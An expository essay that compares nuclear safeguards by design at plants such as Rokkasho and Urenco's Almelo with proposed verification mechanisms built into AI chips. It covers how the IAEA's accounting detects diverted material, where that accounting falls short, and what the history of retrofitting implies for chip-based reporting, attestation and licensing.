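# Safeguards by design in nuclear plants as a precedent for verification built into AI chips

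## How nuclear safeguards work and what is proposed for AI chips

Safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna founded in 1957, uses to verify that states do not use civilian nuclear material and plants to make weapons. Inspectors do part of this work in person and rely on seals, cameras and radiation detectors inside the plants for much of the rest. This equipment works better where the plant's designers have provided space, light and power for it. Planning for these needs from the first drawings is called safeguards by design.

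Governments and researchers now propose something similar for AI accelerators, the chips that perform AI computations. A function in the chip, its firmware or its enclosure would report where the chip is, attest to what it runs, or limit what it can do. A few such functions exist in products on sale, but most are only proposals. The nuclear practice is decades older and has a record of what built-in instruments have detected and missed, and of how well host states (those where the plant or chip is located) and operators (the companies or bodies that run the plant or data centre) have accepted them.

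### The safeguards bargain

Nuclear inspection began with the first states to export reactors and fuel. They required their customers to declare a peaceful purpose, and some sent their own inspectors to check. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) describe in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* how the IAEA took over these arrangements. Its early agreements mostly covered a particular reactor or shipment of fuel, so a state could lawfully keep other material uninspected.

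The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, closed that gap for its members. Every party without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. A committee of IAEA member states then took 82 meetings to write the model text for what are now called comprehensive safeguards agreements. Under such an agreement, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, declares it and describes its plants, and the IAEA has the right and the obligation to check what the state reports.

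The aim of safeguards in the model text is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means removing material from peaceful use for weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors can establish it without finding a weapons workshop. Prevention is not part of the aim, and someone else has to respond to what safeguards detect. The IAEA's Board of Governors reports a breach to the United Nations Security Council, which may impose sanctions. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA says that it offers credible assurance but that absolute assurance is impossible.

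The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats states unequally. The five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards only on plants they choose to offer. States without nuclear weapons may, by arrangement with the IAEA, take material out of safeguards for non-explosive military uses such as submarine propulsion.

The IAEA measures missing material against the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This quantity allows for losses in processing and is not the same as a critical mass, the least amount that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA also uses a conversion time, an estimate of how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The significant quantity determines how small a loss inspectors must be able to detect, and the conversion time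 affects how often they must inspect.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| High enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235, the readily fissile isotope) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |

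### Accounts, seals and inspectors

Material accounting is bookkeeping with a physical stocktake. The plant divides into material balance areas, and the operator measures whatever enters or leaves each of them at fixed places, the key measurement points. About once a year the operator counts what is actually there, and the books close with a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

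At plants that handle nuclear material in sealed items, such as fuel assemblies, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and inspectors check the records if there is any discrepancy. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas never get exactly zero, because measurements have errors and residue stays in pipes and filters. The operator, the national authority and the IAEA each compare the amount unaccounted for at these plants with its estimated uncertainty. A plant that processed 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Large reprocessing plants such as Rokkasho in Japan therefore need much more than an annual count.

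Inspectors remeasure a random sample of items rather than all of them. They look for three kinds of falsification: items missing all or most of their material, items missing part of it, and items missing only a small amount. Detecting each kind requires a more precise instrument than the one before.

With containment and surveillance, inspectors don't have to verify everything again at every visit. Containment means walls, lids and other structures that make undetected access difficult, with tamper-evident seals on the openings. Surveillance means cameras and radiation sensors. Together they preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that something has not changed since an inspector verified it. Much of this equipment records while no inspector is present, and some of it transmits data off site.

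Inspections range from the scheduled annual stocktake to visits at short notice. Inspectors also check that the plant itself matches what the state declared, which is called design information verification. They start during construction, when they may photograph the concrete forms before the pour, according to the IAEA's 2014 guide for designers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*. Later they walk through the finished plant with the drawings, looking for features that the drawings omit.

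A light water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, shows how the pieces fit. The guide treats it as one material balance area with three places where fuel rests (A to C) and four where it moves (1 to 4):

delivery (1) → fresh fuel store (A) → loading (2) → core (B) → unloading (3) → spent fuel pond (C) → shipment (4)

An inspector can count the assemblies in the fresh fuel store, read their serial numbers and check them with a gamma detector. Inspectors can tell spent fuel in the pond from a dummy by its blue glow and radiation. Fuel in the core is harder to verify because nobody can take an assembly out and measure it while the reactor runs. The fuel also keeps changing as uranium fissions and plutonium builds up in amounts that are hard to calculate and even harder to measure. For the core, the IAEA relies on seals, cameras and monitors of reactor power.

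An operator who wants to steal fuel might replace it with dummies, or borrow assemblies from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can counter borrowing by inspecting both plants at once. An operator might also leave the declared fuel alone, put undeclared uranium in or beside the core, and remove it after some of it has turned into plutonium. Accounting can't detect this because the uranium was never recorded. According to the guide, such misuse can be difficult to detect.

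### What safeguards by design adds

The IAEA defines safeguards by design as taking international safeguards into account in every phase of a plant's life, from the first concept through construction and operation to decommissioning. The practice is voluntary and, in the words of the IAEA's guide, "not a new legal requirement". Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build, but design changes, such as moving a crane to give a camera a clear view, are left to discussion among the designer, operator, state and IAEA. A state can make parts of the guidance compulsory by writing them into its own rules, though they remain optional under international law. On its current web page about the practice, the IAEA encourages regulators to require attention to safeguards before licensing.

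The usual argument for safeguards by design is that it avoids retrofits. Designers historically considered safeguards late, when the walls were already built and adding a cable meant making a new hole in the concrete. *Safeguards by Design*, Whitlock's 2022 article in the IAEA's magazine, gives the example of a spent fuel store, where planning for seals in advance spares the operator disruption for years afterwards.

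Safeguards by design covers two kinds of feature, and the guide's list of ways to make diversion harder mixes them. Some, such as prepared camera mounts and legible serial numbers, help inspectors see but don't obstruct diversion. Others obstruct it directly. For example, a containment building with few openings has fewer routes for removing fuel, and it also leaves inspectors fewer seals to check. Engineers use the term "proliferation resistance" for the degree to which a nuclear system's features impede its use for weapons by the host state. A plant can be easy to inspect and still easy to misuse, or difficult on both counts.

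### Why anyone wants to verify a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built to perform many multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 billion transistors, and developers link thousands of such chips to train a large model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard case for regulating AI through this hardware: large training runs need conspicuous amounts of power and equipment, exporters can refuse to sell the chips, and the operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to control.

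The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules depend on officials being able to find out, after a sale, who uses a chip and whether it has moved on through a third country. Ansari points out that the controls themselves do not provide this ability. US legislation known as the Chip Security Act is meant to provide it.

Treaty proposals would require more. One that Ansari surveys, by Belfield, combines an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA with a chip agreement modeled on the NPT. States that agreed to cap the size of training runs would want proof that their rivals kept to the cap. Current law offers no precedent for such proof. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, but it relies on developers to report their own figures.

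Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. The list includes measures outside the hardware, such as cloud billing records. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are in the chip, its firmware or its enclosure, fall into similar groups based on what the device does.

Reporting mechanisms send out information about where a chip is or how it is being used. The best-known is location verification, which usually estimates a chip's distance from how long its signed replies take to arrive. The H100 also has counters for operations, memory traffic and power draw, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware.

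With attestation, a device issues a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or state, which an outsider can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies this idea to whole workloads. The operator who loads a job declares whether it is training or use and where in memory the model and data will sit, and the hardware certifies the workload. As with a nuclear declaration, the operator's declarations can be incomplete. An operator might hide some certificates or include chips that never issue any, so inspectors have to establish that the declared jobs are the only ones.

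Limiting mechanisms restrict what the chip can do. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes offline licensing, in which the chip runs only with a signed authorisation that carries a budget and an expiry date. The chip enforces both without a network connection. Limiting is therefore analogous to proliferation resistance, whereas reporting and attesting help inspectors observe, as camera mounts do in a nuclear plant.

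Little of this is ready for use against a determined state. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, plus another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. Retrofitting existing chips may be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests one to two years to develop a device that sits beside the chip, and another year to mass-produce and install it. But retrofitting requires finding the chips already sold, whereas a function built into new chips reaches every buyer through a handful of factories. The case for designing verification in early therefore differs partly from the nuclear one, because a reactor stays where it was built.

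### Four tests for both fields

The comparison considers detection, tampering and burden. Detection covers what a mechanism would reveal, and how large a violation could grow or how long it could last before being revealed. Tampering matters because the party being checked holds every instrument. Ansari argues that chips should aim for hardware that shows interference, as IAEA seals do, because hardware that withstands every attack by a state is not achievable. The burden includes the price of the equipment, lost output and exposed secrets, and it matters who bears it.

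Nuclear safeguards and verification built into chips could also differ in whether the state consents. The IAEA has instruments in a plant because the host state signed an agreement. An exporter could build a function into a chip without asking the state where the chip ends up. This makes the function easier to introduce, but the state may resent it more.

### What leaves a trace

Detecting prohibited computation is fundamentally different from detecting nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that identifies them. They have weight, nobody can copy them, and 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as when the NPT came into force. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no comparable physical traces to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. The racks draw power and give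 off heat whether or not a treaty allows the model being trained.

Coarser distinctions are possible. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs, from signs such as power draw and network traffic. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who were. Telling training from a climate simulation is also easier than telling lawful training from unlawful training. Attestation gets closer because it works from inside the machine, but *Resourced Authority* says it delivers "facts, not semantics", meaning that it can show that a given model used a given amount of computation but not whether the result was harmful. AI also has no stable counterpart to the significant quantity. The computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months, according to a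 figure Ansari cites, so a threshold fixed in law soon stops marking the frontier.

Nuclear safeguards are a closer analogy for tracking chips than for verifying what they compute. Like a fuel assembly, a chip is a countable object with a serial number, so an inspector can notice if it is missing. Computation is more like the secret irradiation of material in a reactor, but the analogy is weaker here because irradiation produces plutonium, which a detector can recognise.

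## Building measurement into plutonium reprocessing plants

A reprocessing plant recovers plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Machines chop up the fuel rods, acid dissolves the pieces, and a chemical process separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies as they arrive. After that the plutonium is a liquid in pipes and tanks, many of them in concrete rooms called cells, which become too radioactive for anyone to enter. At Rokkasho in northern Japan, the largest and most complex plant for which the IAEA has had to design an inspection scheme, the material takes this route:

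spent fuel pond → shearing → dissolving → input accountability tank → separation → concentration → conversion to powder → store

The input accountability tank provides the first accurate measurement of how much plutonium has arrived. Until then, everyone relies on the reactor operator's calculation of what the fuel contains. The process ends with a powder of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, known as MOX, which another plant can make into new fuel.

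*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces how the IAEA went from watching operators take measurements in finished plants to having its own instruments designed into the plants. Johnson led the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, so she is partly reporting on her own work, but she and Ehinger are candid about what went wrong.

### Plants finished before the inspectors arrived

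The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. The United States had volunteered the fuel of two reactors as a test case, and inspectors followed it from manufacture to reprocessing. At West Valley they mostly watched the operator take readings and recorded what the operator's instruments showed. The plant's commercial customers, who settled their bills according to how much material the plant recovered, were stricter. Their agents began sending diluted samples to independent laboratories, a practice the IAEA later adopted.

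West Valley was already running when the inspectors came, and the rules of the time did little to prevent the same thing at other plants. A new plant's design information questionnaire, the form that describes the plant to the IAEA, was due only six months before operation began. By then the building was complete and the operator was probably well into testing it, so any instrument the inspectors requested had to fit the existing plant. States must now send preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build, which gives inspectors much more time. Japan supplied the first information on J-MOX, a fuel plant next to Rokkasho, in 2005. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, dates the start of construction to October 2010.

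The small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, West Germany, ran from 1971 to 1990 and had an output of about 300 kg of plutonium a year. It operated continuously, so the IAEA kept inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. They copied events by hand from the paper strip charts of 25 tanks. This was an early form of solution monitoring, which tracks the level of liquid in each tank over time. Nobody had secured the charts against tampering, but an operator trying to hide something would have had to falsify several of them consistently. Ehinger and Johnson consider the plant easier to understand than its more modern successors, because inspectors could see at a glance what a tank was doing, while later inspectors had to search a database. The IAEA also learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis. This left undissolved bits of fuel unmeasured, which probably contributed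 to discrepancies in the accounts.

The Japanese plant at Tokai, which opened in the late 1970s, could process about 100 t of fuel a year, roughly three times as much as Karlsruhe. The United States organised a programme to develop instruments for it, including electronic pressure gauges to replace water-filled tubes. In 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan that listed 28 needs and lasted about ten years. The plan showed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough, that the builders had not treated safeguards as a priority, and that the early retrofits were either unusable or inadequate. Some gaps remained. The IAEA concluded that a system for taking samples with no inspector present would be too intrusive and expensive to add, and Ehinger and Johnson describe laying data lines in a finished plant as nearly impossible.

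Some retrofits at Tokai worked. Engineers eventually fitted new gauges to the main tanks, and inspectors found the data valuable. Earlier planning couldn't have provided these gauges, because the ones available when Japan built Tokai could not send their readings to a computer. Late involvement therefore explains only part of the trouble there.

### Preparing Rokkasho for inspection

In the 1980s Japan decided to build a plant that could reprocess 800 t of fuel a year, eight times Tokai's capacity. The IAEA had no model for inspecting a plant of that size, and other governments doubted that it could inspect one. Japan paid for much of LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), an international forum on the problem. More than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA worked from 1988 to 1992 and recommended early design information, more frequent accounting, unattended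 instruments and an on-site laboratory. They preferred separate instruments for inspectors but accepted that limited money and space would sometimes force inspectors to share the operator's. According to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger 2010), the forum affected the inspection scheme much more than it affected the plant.

Design information arrived early, and inspectors could visit the site and plan their staffing years ahead. The Japanese side also built an exact copy of the input accountability tank at a demonstration facility to learn how well it could be measured before installing the real one.

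The copy did not prevent a serious fault. The tank's level gauge blows air through thin pipes, called dip tubes, that reach into the liquid. The pressure needed to push the air out depends on the depth and density of the liquid above the opening. The builders had put sheaths around the tubes to hold them steady during mixing. During trials without radioactive material, air collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which took considerable time and money. The operator could still do this because the tank was not yet radioactive.

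Inspectors had to do most of their work before this deadline, because once the operator closed a cell and started the process, nobody could go in to compare the pipes with the drawings. They could not check every relevant feature, so they ranked them by importance, checked the most important ones completely and took small random samples of the rest. They traced and documented critical pipe runs, then rechecked some at random shortly before the cells closed for good, in case anyone had altered the piping. For this work the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy developed a laser scanner that records a room in three dimensions, so that a later scan can show whether anything has moved. In 2010 the scanner still needed modification before inspectors could use it in contaminated areas, where it would be most useful.

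Inspectors also took part in calibrating the tanks. A pressure reading can't be converted into a volume until someone has added known amounts of liquid and recorded the gauge reading at each step, partly because of the fittings inside each tank. The operator had to calibrate hundreds of tanks, and the IAEA decided that just under 100 of them mattered for safeguards. For the least important of these, it derived its own equations from the operator's calibration data. For more important tanks, inspectors watched at least one full calibration and recorded the data independently, and for the most important they watched three. The work was slow and will be hard to repeat, because much of the calibration equipment stood inside cells that are now closed. For future checks, liquid will have to be added from outside the cells, often through different pipes. Ehinger and Johnson recommend building permanent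 calibration equipment into future plants.

In the finished plant, twelve key tanks have the inspectors' own high-precision gauges, which measured volume to within 0.05% in trials. For another 80 tanks, inspectors receive a copy of the signal from the operator's sensors. Software compares each filling and emptying with the expected pattern and checks that liquid leaving one tank arrives in the next. If someone drew off solution between two tanks, the volumes would no longer match.

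Inspectors can't tell from volume and density how much plutonium the liquid contains, so they also need samples. At Rokkasho, pneumatic tubes carry the samples in small vials to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with the Japanese state inspectorate. Previously, inspectors dried small samples and shipped them to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. The Rokkasho laboratory can analyse larger samples and return results sooner, and there is less opportunity for anyone to tamper with the samples in transit.

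A central computer at Rokkasho collects data from more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, compares them with the operator's declarations and flags discrepancies for the inspectors. Johnson estimated in an interview with Cohen, in *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, that the computer system would replace four or five inspectors when the plant was in full operation. She also said that the monitors for volume, flow and concentration had to be built in because they couldn't be retrofitted. Tokai's engineers did retrofit tank gauges, but Rokkasho has several times as much equipment to connect.

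### What starting early did not solve

Two obstacles made it hard for the IAEA to use its early access to the drawings to request changes to the plant. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), was already bound by contract to a French design, which Johnson described to Cohen as "pretty much cast in stone". Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA also could not yet state its requirements and had no clear idea of its overall inspection scheme. They regard this as normal for a new kind of plant, and recommend continuous discussion among the IAEA, the state and the operator.

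The sampling system was better than any before it, but it follows a programme set in advance and can serve only a few tanks at a time. Inspectors wanted to take many samples at once, and to take some at random and at short notice. The operator could not provide this, even after extensively planning and simulating its stocktaking.

The IAEA started on the software for the inspectors' data system much too late, although nothing in the French design obstructed it. By then the operator had settled how it would format and transmit its declarations, and both had to change at considerable cost. Most of the shared instruments had also arrived with little or no protection to assure inspectors that the data were genuine, and adding it afterwards was expensive.

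The participants disagree about shared instruments. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a paper from JNFL and the contractor Orano Federal Services, describes splitting the operator's signals as part of an effort to reduce installation and maintenance costs. Ehinger and Johnson think instruments owned and controlled by the IAEA might have been cheaper in the end, and they recommend separate instruments wherever there is room. LASCAR's advice to share instruments came early enough for designers to use, but experience did not support it.

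### How much plutonium could go missing

Even with this equipment, accounting alone cannot detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a plant of Rokkasho's size. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, quote a calculation that Johnson published in 2009. It assumes that the plant runs at full capacity, that spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, and that the overall measurement uncertainty is 1%:

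plutonium processed in a year = 800,000 kg × 1% = 8,000 kg

measurement uncertainty = 8,000 kg × 1% = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities

How large a loss inspectors could detect depends on when they raise an alarm. If they investigate every small discrepancy, they will constantly interrupt an honest operator. The IAEA's advisory group on safeguards recommends at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms in less than 5% of cases. Taking 95% and 5% as the limits, assume also that the 80 kg is one standard deviation, that errors follow a normal distribution, and that the books close once a year. To keep false alarms at 5%, the alarm has to be set 1.65 standard deviations above zero, at 132 kg. For the measured discrepancy to exceed that level 95% of the time, the true loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations higher:

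detectable loss = 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg, which would correspond to fuel with about 0.93% plutonium. Under the assumptions above, smaller losses have these chances of setting off the alarm:

| Plutonium removed in a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
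| 264 kg | 95% |

An operator who took enough plutonium for one bomb would be hardly more likely to set off the alarm than one who took none. Reducing the measurement uncertainty to 0.7% would lower the detectable loss to about 185 kg, but Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8% would leave Rokkasho far from the goal. Detecting a loss of 8 kg by the same rule would require an uncertainty of about 0.03% of the year's throughput.

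Near-real-time accounting reduces the problem by balancing the accounts more often, so that less material passes through in each period. If Rokkasho ran for 250 days a year, it would process 32 kg of plutonium a day, or 224 kg a week. One per cent of that is 2.2 kg, and the detectable loss would be about 7.4 kg, slightly less than a significant quantity. The real figure would be higher, because this leaves out any error in measuring what is still in the tanks at the start and end of the week. Kuperman and colleagues cite Marvin Miller of MIT, who also found, in a 1990 paper, that weekly stocktakes were frequent enough to detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity.

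A full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate the contents from instruments while the process runs. Some of the plutonium is in pipes, evaporators and separation columns where nobody can measure it directly, so JNFL built scale models of a column and an evaporator to work out how much they hold. At Tokai, studies of near-real-time accounting began in 1978, but routine use did not begin until 1991, and unreliable figures for the operator's measurement errors still hampered inspectors. At Rokkasho, the IAEA chose smaller checks about every ten days because the sampling system could not serve enough tanks at once for a monthly check.

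Near-real-time accounting also detects sudden theft better than slow theft. If a gauge consistently reads slightly high, the error accumulates over the year, and a slow theft can look the same.

### Can monitoring make up the difference?

The IAEA also collects evidence that doesn't depend on the plutonium balance. Johnson and Ehinger describe continuous monitoring of the process as the centrepiece of the scheme at Rokkasho. Inspectors use it to check whether the plant is running as the operator declared, in addition to checking whether the plutonium totals agree. To remove plutonium, someone would have to move liquid, open a route out or change the chemistry, and each could leave a trace in the tank levels, the camera images or the radiation readings. Inspectors also track neptunium, another element in spent fuel, because an undeclared change in the process might send it to the wrong place.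 Johnson argued in 2009 that many of the additional measures could be random inspections at short notice.

Critics don't think this is enough. Two years before safeguards began at Rokkasho, Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) claimed that the system would be unable to detect the removal of large quantities of plutonium each year. Kuperman and colleagues make a fuller case, based on what happened at other plants.

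One example is a MOX fuel plant at Tokai, separate from the reprocessing plant, where powder stuck to the inside of the glove boxes (sealed workstations that operators reach into through gloves). By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. Even if all of it was in the boxes, the instruments were too imprecise for the IAEA to rule out, with 95% confidence, that a significant quantity had gone elsewhere. The operator refused to open the boxes until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. By November 1996, the operator had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg, which could still exceed a significant quantity.

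Japan reported in 2003 that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the fuel should have contained. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casing and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Critics questioned how Japan could be so precise about material that is so hard to measure.

Britain's THORP plant at Sellafield is the most troubling case for the argument that monitoring can make up for weak accounting. A pipe feeding one of its accountancy tanks leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, into the surrounding space. Neither the operator nor the European inspectors noticed for about eight months, although the operator had claimed in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully operational. The first clue came when accounting showed an odd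 difference between the plutonium expected and the plutonium measured, while several safety detectors were malfunctioning. Nobody stole anything, and the solution stayed inside the plant. But the loss was many times a significant quantity, and the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium is to detect a sudden diversion within a month.

The critics overstate part of their case. Kuperman and colleagues say that the additional measures Johnson called for had not been implemented by 2014, but Ehinger and Johnson had described the tank monitors, cameras and radiation detectors in the plant in 2009. The criticism may be fair for short-notice inspections, which the sampling system makes difficult. Kuperman and colleagues also say that the IAEA has to share its on-site laboratory with the operator, which they call a tampering risk. Ehinger and Johnson say the IAEA shares it with the state inspectorate.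 This is a smaller concern but still a real one, because safeguards are meant to check the state.

Johnson concedes that accounting can't meet the goal, and the critics concede that cameras and seals are useful, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much confidence monitoring adds. Nobody has estimated this convincingly, and neither of the reports by Johnson and Ehinger gives a probability that the combined system would detect a diversion. Plants like Rokkasho have also had cooperative hosts. Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues (2016) write in *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* that the project could not have succeeded without a high level of collaboration. Kuperman and colleagues infer that the approach would work less well in a state that resisted.

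### Unfinished plants and chips without rules

The combined system has not been tested at full scale, because Rokkasho has never entered commercial operation, although IAEA safeguards have been in force there since March 2006. Construction began in 1993, and the plant was originally due to be completed in 1997. Trial runs with real spent fuel from 2006 to 2008 exposed problems in turning the waste into glass, and Japan introduced stricter safety rules after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Suzuki's *Rokkasho Redux* counts the 2022 postponement as the 26th. In September 2026, a Japan Times article republished by nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, still described completion as repeatedly postponed.

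J-MOX, which is to turn Rokkasho's powder into fuel, had the early start on safeguards that Tokai lacked. The IAEA set up a project for the plant in 2005, and a joint technical committee has applied the lessons of Rokkasho since 2006. The committee must approve the design and testing of shared instruments before work moves to the next stage. The plans include more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, and engineers used virtual tours to choose positions for equipment before the rooms were built.

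But the Fukushima accident halted construction, and the main building did not go ahead until September 2022. In about 2024, Chew and colleagues reported that JNFL was reconsidering its schedule and that the IAEA was rewriting its 2006 draft of the inspection scheme to match its current goals for Japan. They also warned that some equipment could age and some software could become outdated before the plant opened. Early planning gave the IAEA a say in the design, but the agency's requirements still changed afterwards.

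Chip designers would face a harder version of this problem. Rokkasho's builders could cut the sheaths out of a faulty tank, but nobody can rework the circuits of a finished chip. Firmware updates can correct some mistakes, but they can't add a protected counter or secure key storage that the designers left out. If a treaty later required such a feature, states would have to wait for another generation of chips, and Ansari's figures suggest that developing those chips and bringing them into wide use could take most of a decade. Inspectors would also have to know what they wanted before the chips were made. At Rokkasho, the IAEA didn't know what it wanted early enough, despite three decades of experience with nuclear plants. Nobody has comparable experience of inspecting AI computation, and no international inspectorate for it exists yet.

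Building general provisions into chips would therefore make more sense than building in particular limits. A processor could sign its own measurements, store them where the owner's software can't alter them, and accept new reporting rules later. These features would be useful under many possible agreements, just as spare cable routes through a wall are useful whatever camera an inspector chooses. A limit on the size of a training run could be obsolete before the chip reached a data centre. But if a chip could accept new rules after its sale, buyers would be less certain what they had agreed to.

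Rokkasho's measurement limit applies less directly to AI chips. A digital counter can record operations exactly and does not drift like a tank gauge, so its errors need not grow with the amount of computation. Inspectors would have more reason to worry about chips that send no reports and counters that the operator has altered. The H100's debugging counters, which software can access, resemble Rokkasho's shared instruments before the IAEA secured them.

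## Inspecting enrichment plants without revealing centrifuge secrets

A uranium enrichment plant is in some ways easier to inspect than a reprocessing plant, because people can safely walk beside the machines and the uranium arrives and leaves in steel cylinders that inspectors can weigh. But the plant's owner doesn't want outsiders to see the machines. Inspectors would face a similar obstacle at AI data centres, whose owners also have secrets to protect.

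### How a cascade works and how an operator could misuse it

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and most power reactors need 3 to 5%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules with uranium-238 move towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves little. Engineers therefore connect many side by side as a stage and pass the enriched gas from each stage to the next, in an arrangement called a cascade. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, analyse an example plant in which each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2. Eleven stages are enough for reactor fuel:

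0.00715 × 1.2¹¹ = 0.053, or about 5% uranium-235

Inspectors have to detect three kinds of cheating. The operator could divert some of the declared uranium, feed undeclared uranium through the cascades without recording the product, or enrich uranium beyond the declared level, in the worst case for weapons. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of low enriched uranium within a year, and of high enriched uranium within a month.

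The shorter deadline reflects how quickly a fuel plant could switch to making weapons material. Engineers measure enrichment effort as separative work. By Goldston and colleagues' idealised figures, producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5 tonnes of separative work from natural uranium, but only 1.2 tonnes from uranium already enriched to 5%. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already done about three-quarters of the work.

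The example plant can do 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors, and has eight units of ten cascades each. If the operator re-piped one unit so that nine cascades raised 5% uranium to 34% and the tenth raised that to 94%, the plant could make about 12 significant quantities a month, with the other seven units supplying the re-piped one. This estimate excludes re-piping time, and Goldston and colleagues offer the scenario only as a rough guide.

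### Why owners closed the cascade halls

A competitor or a state that wanted a bomb could copy a centrifuge if it learned how the machine was built. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method (Boyer 2014, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*), so a secret centrifuge plant is smaller and harder to find. Owners could argue that keeping inspectors away from the machines also helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

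They had some legal support. Under the model safeguards agreement, a state may request a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, as the IAEA notes in *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019). Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves without seeing what happens inside. If the area covers the whole cascade hall, they can still notice missing cylinders, but they can't see an unrecorded connection through which undeclared uranium enters, or a change in the piping between cascades.

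The conflict came to a head at Urenco's plant in Almelo, the Netherlands. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) traces the multinational company to a 1970 treaty. The treaty's parties, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, took responsibility for protecting the centrifuge technology, according to Hibbs and Rengifo (2013). In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA official recalls that his inspectors were not allowed inside the plant. He thought they could give no assurance about diversion or higher enrichment from outside.

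### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disputes over access had prevented a standard inspection scheme for more than a decade. In November 1980, six states with centrifuge technology set up a joint project to settle the disputes: Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

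The participants looked for ways to check a cascade hall while revealing as little as possible. In a US paper for the project, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of measures, ways of carrying them out and objectives. They reduced these to ten candidates for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. For radiation monitors, the basic choice was who would handle the equipment inside the hall:

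| Arrangement | Who enters the hall | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors install and service fixed monitors | Inspectors, repeatedly | They may see secrets |
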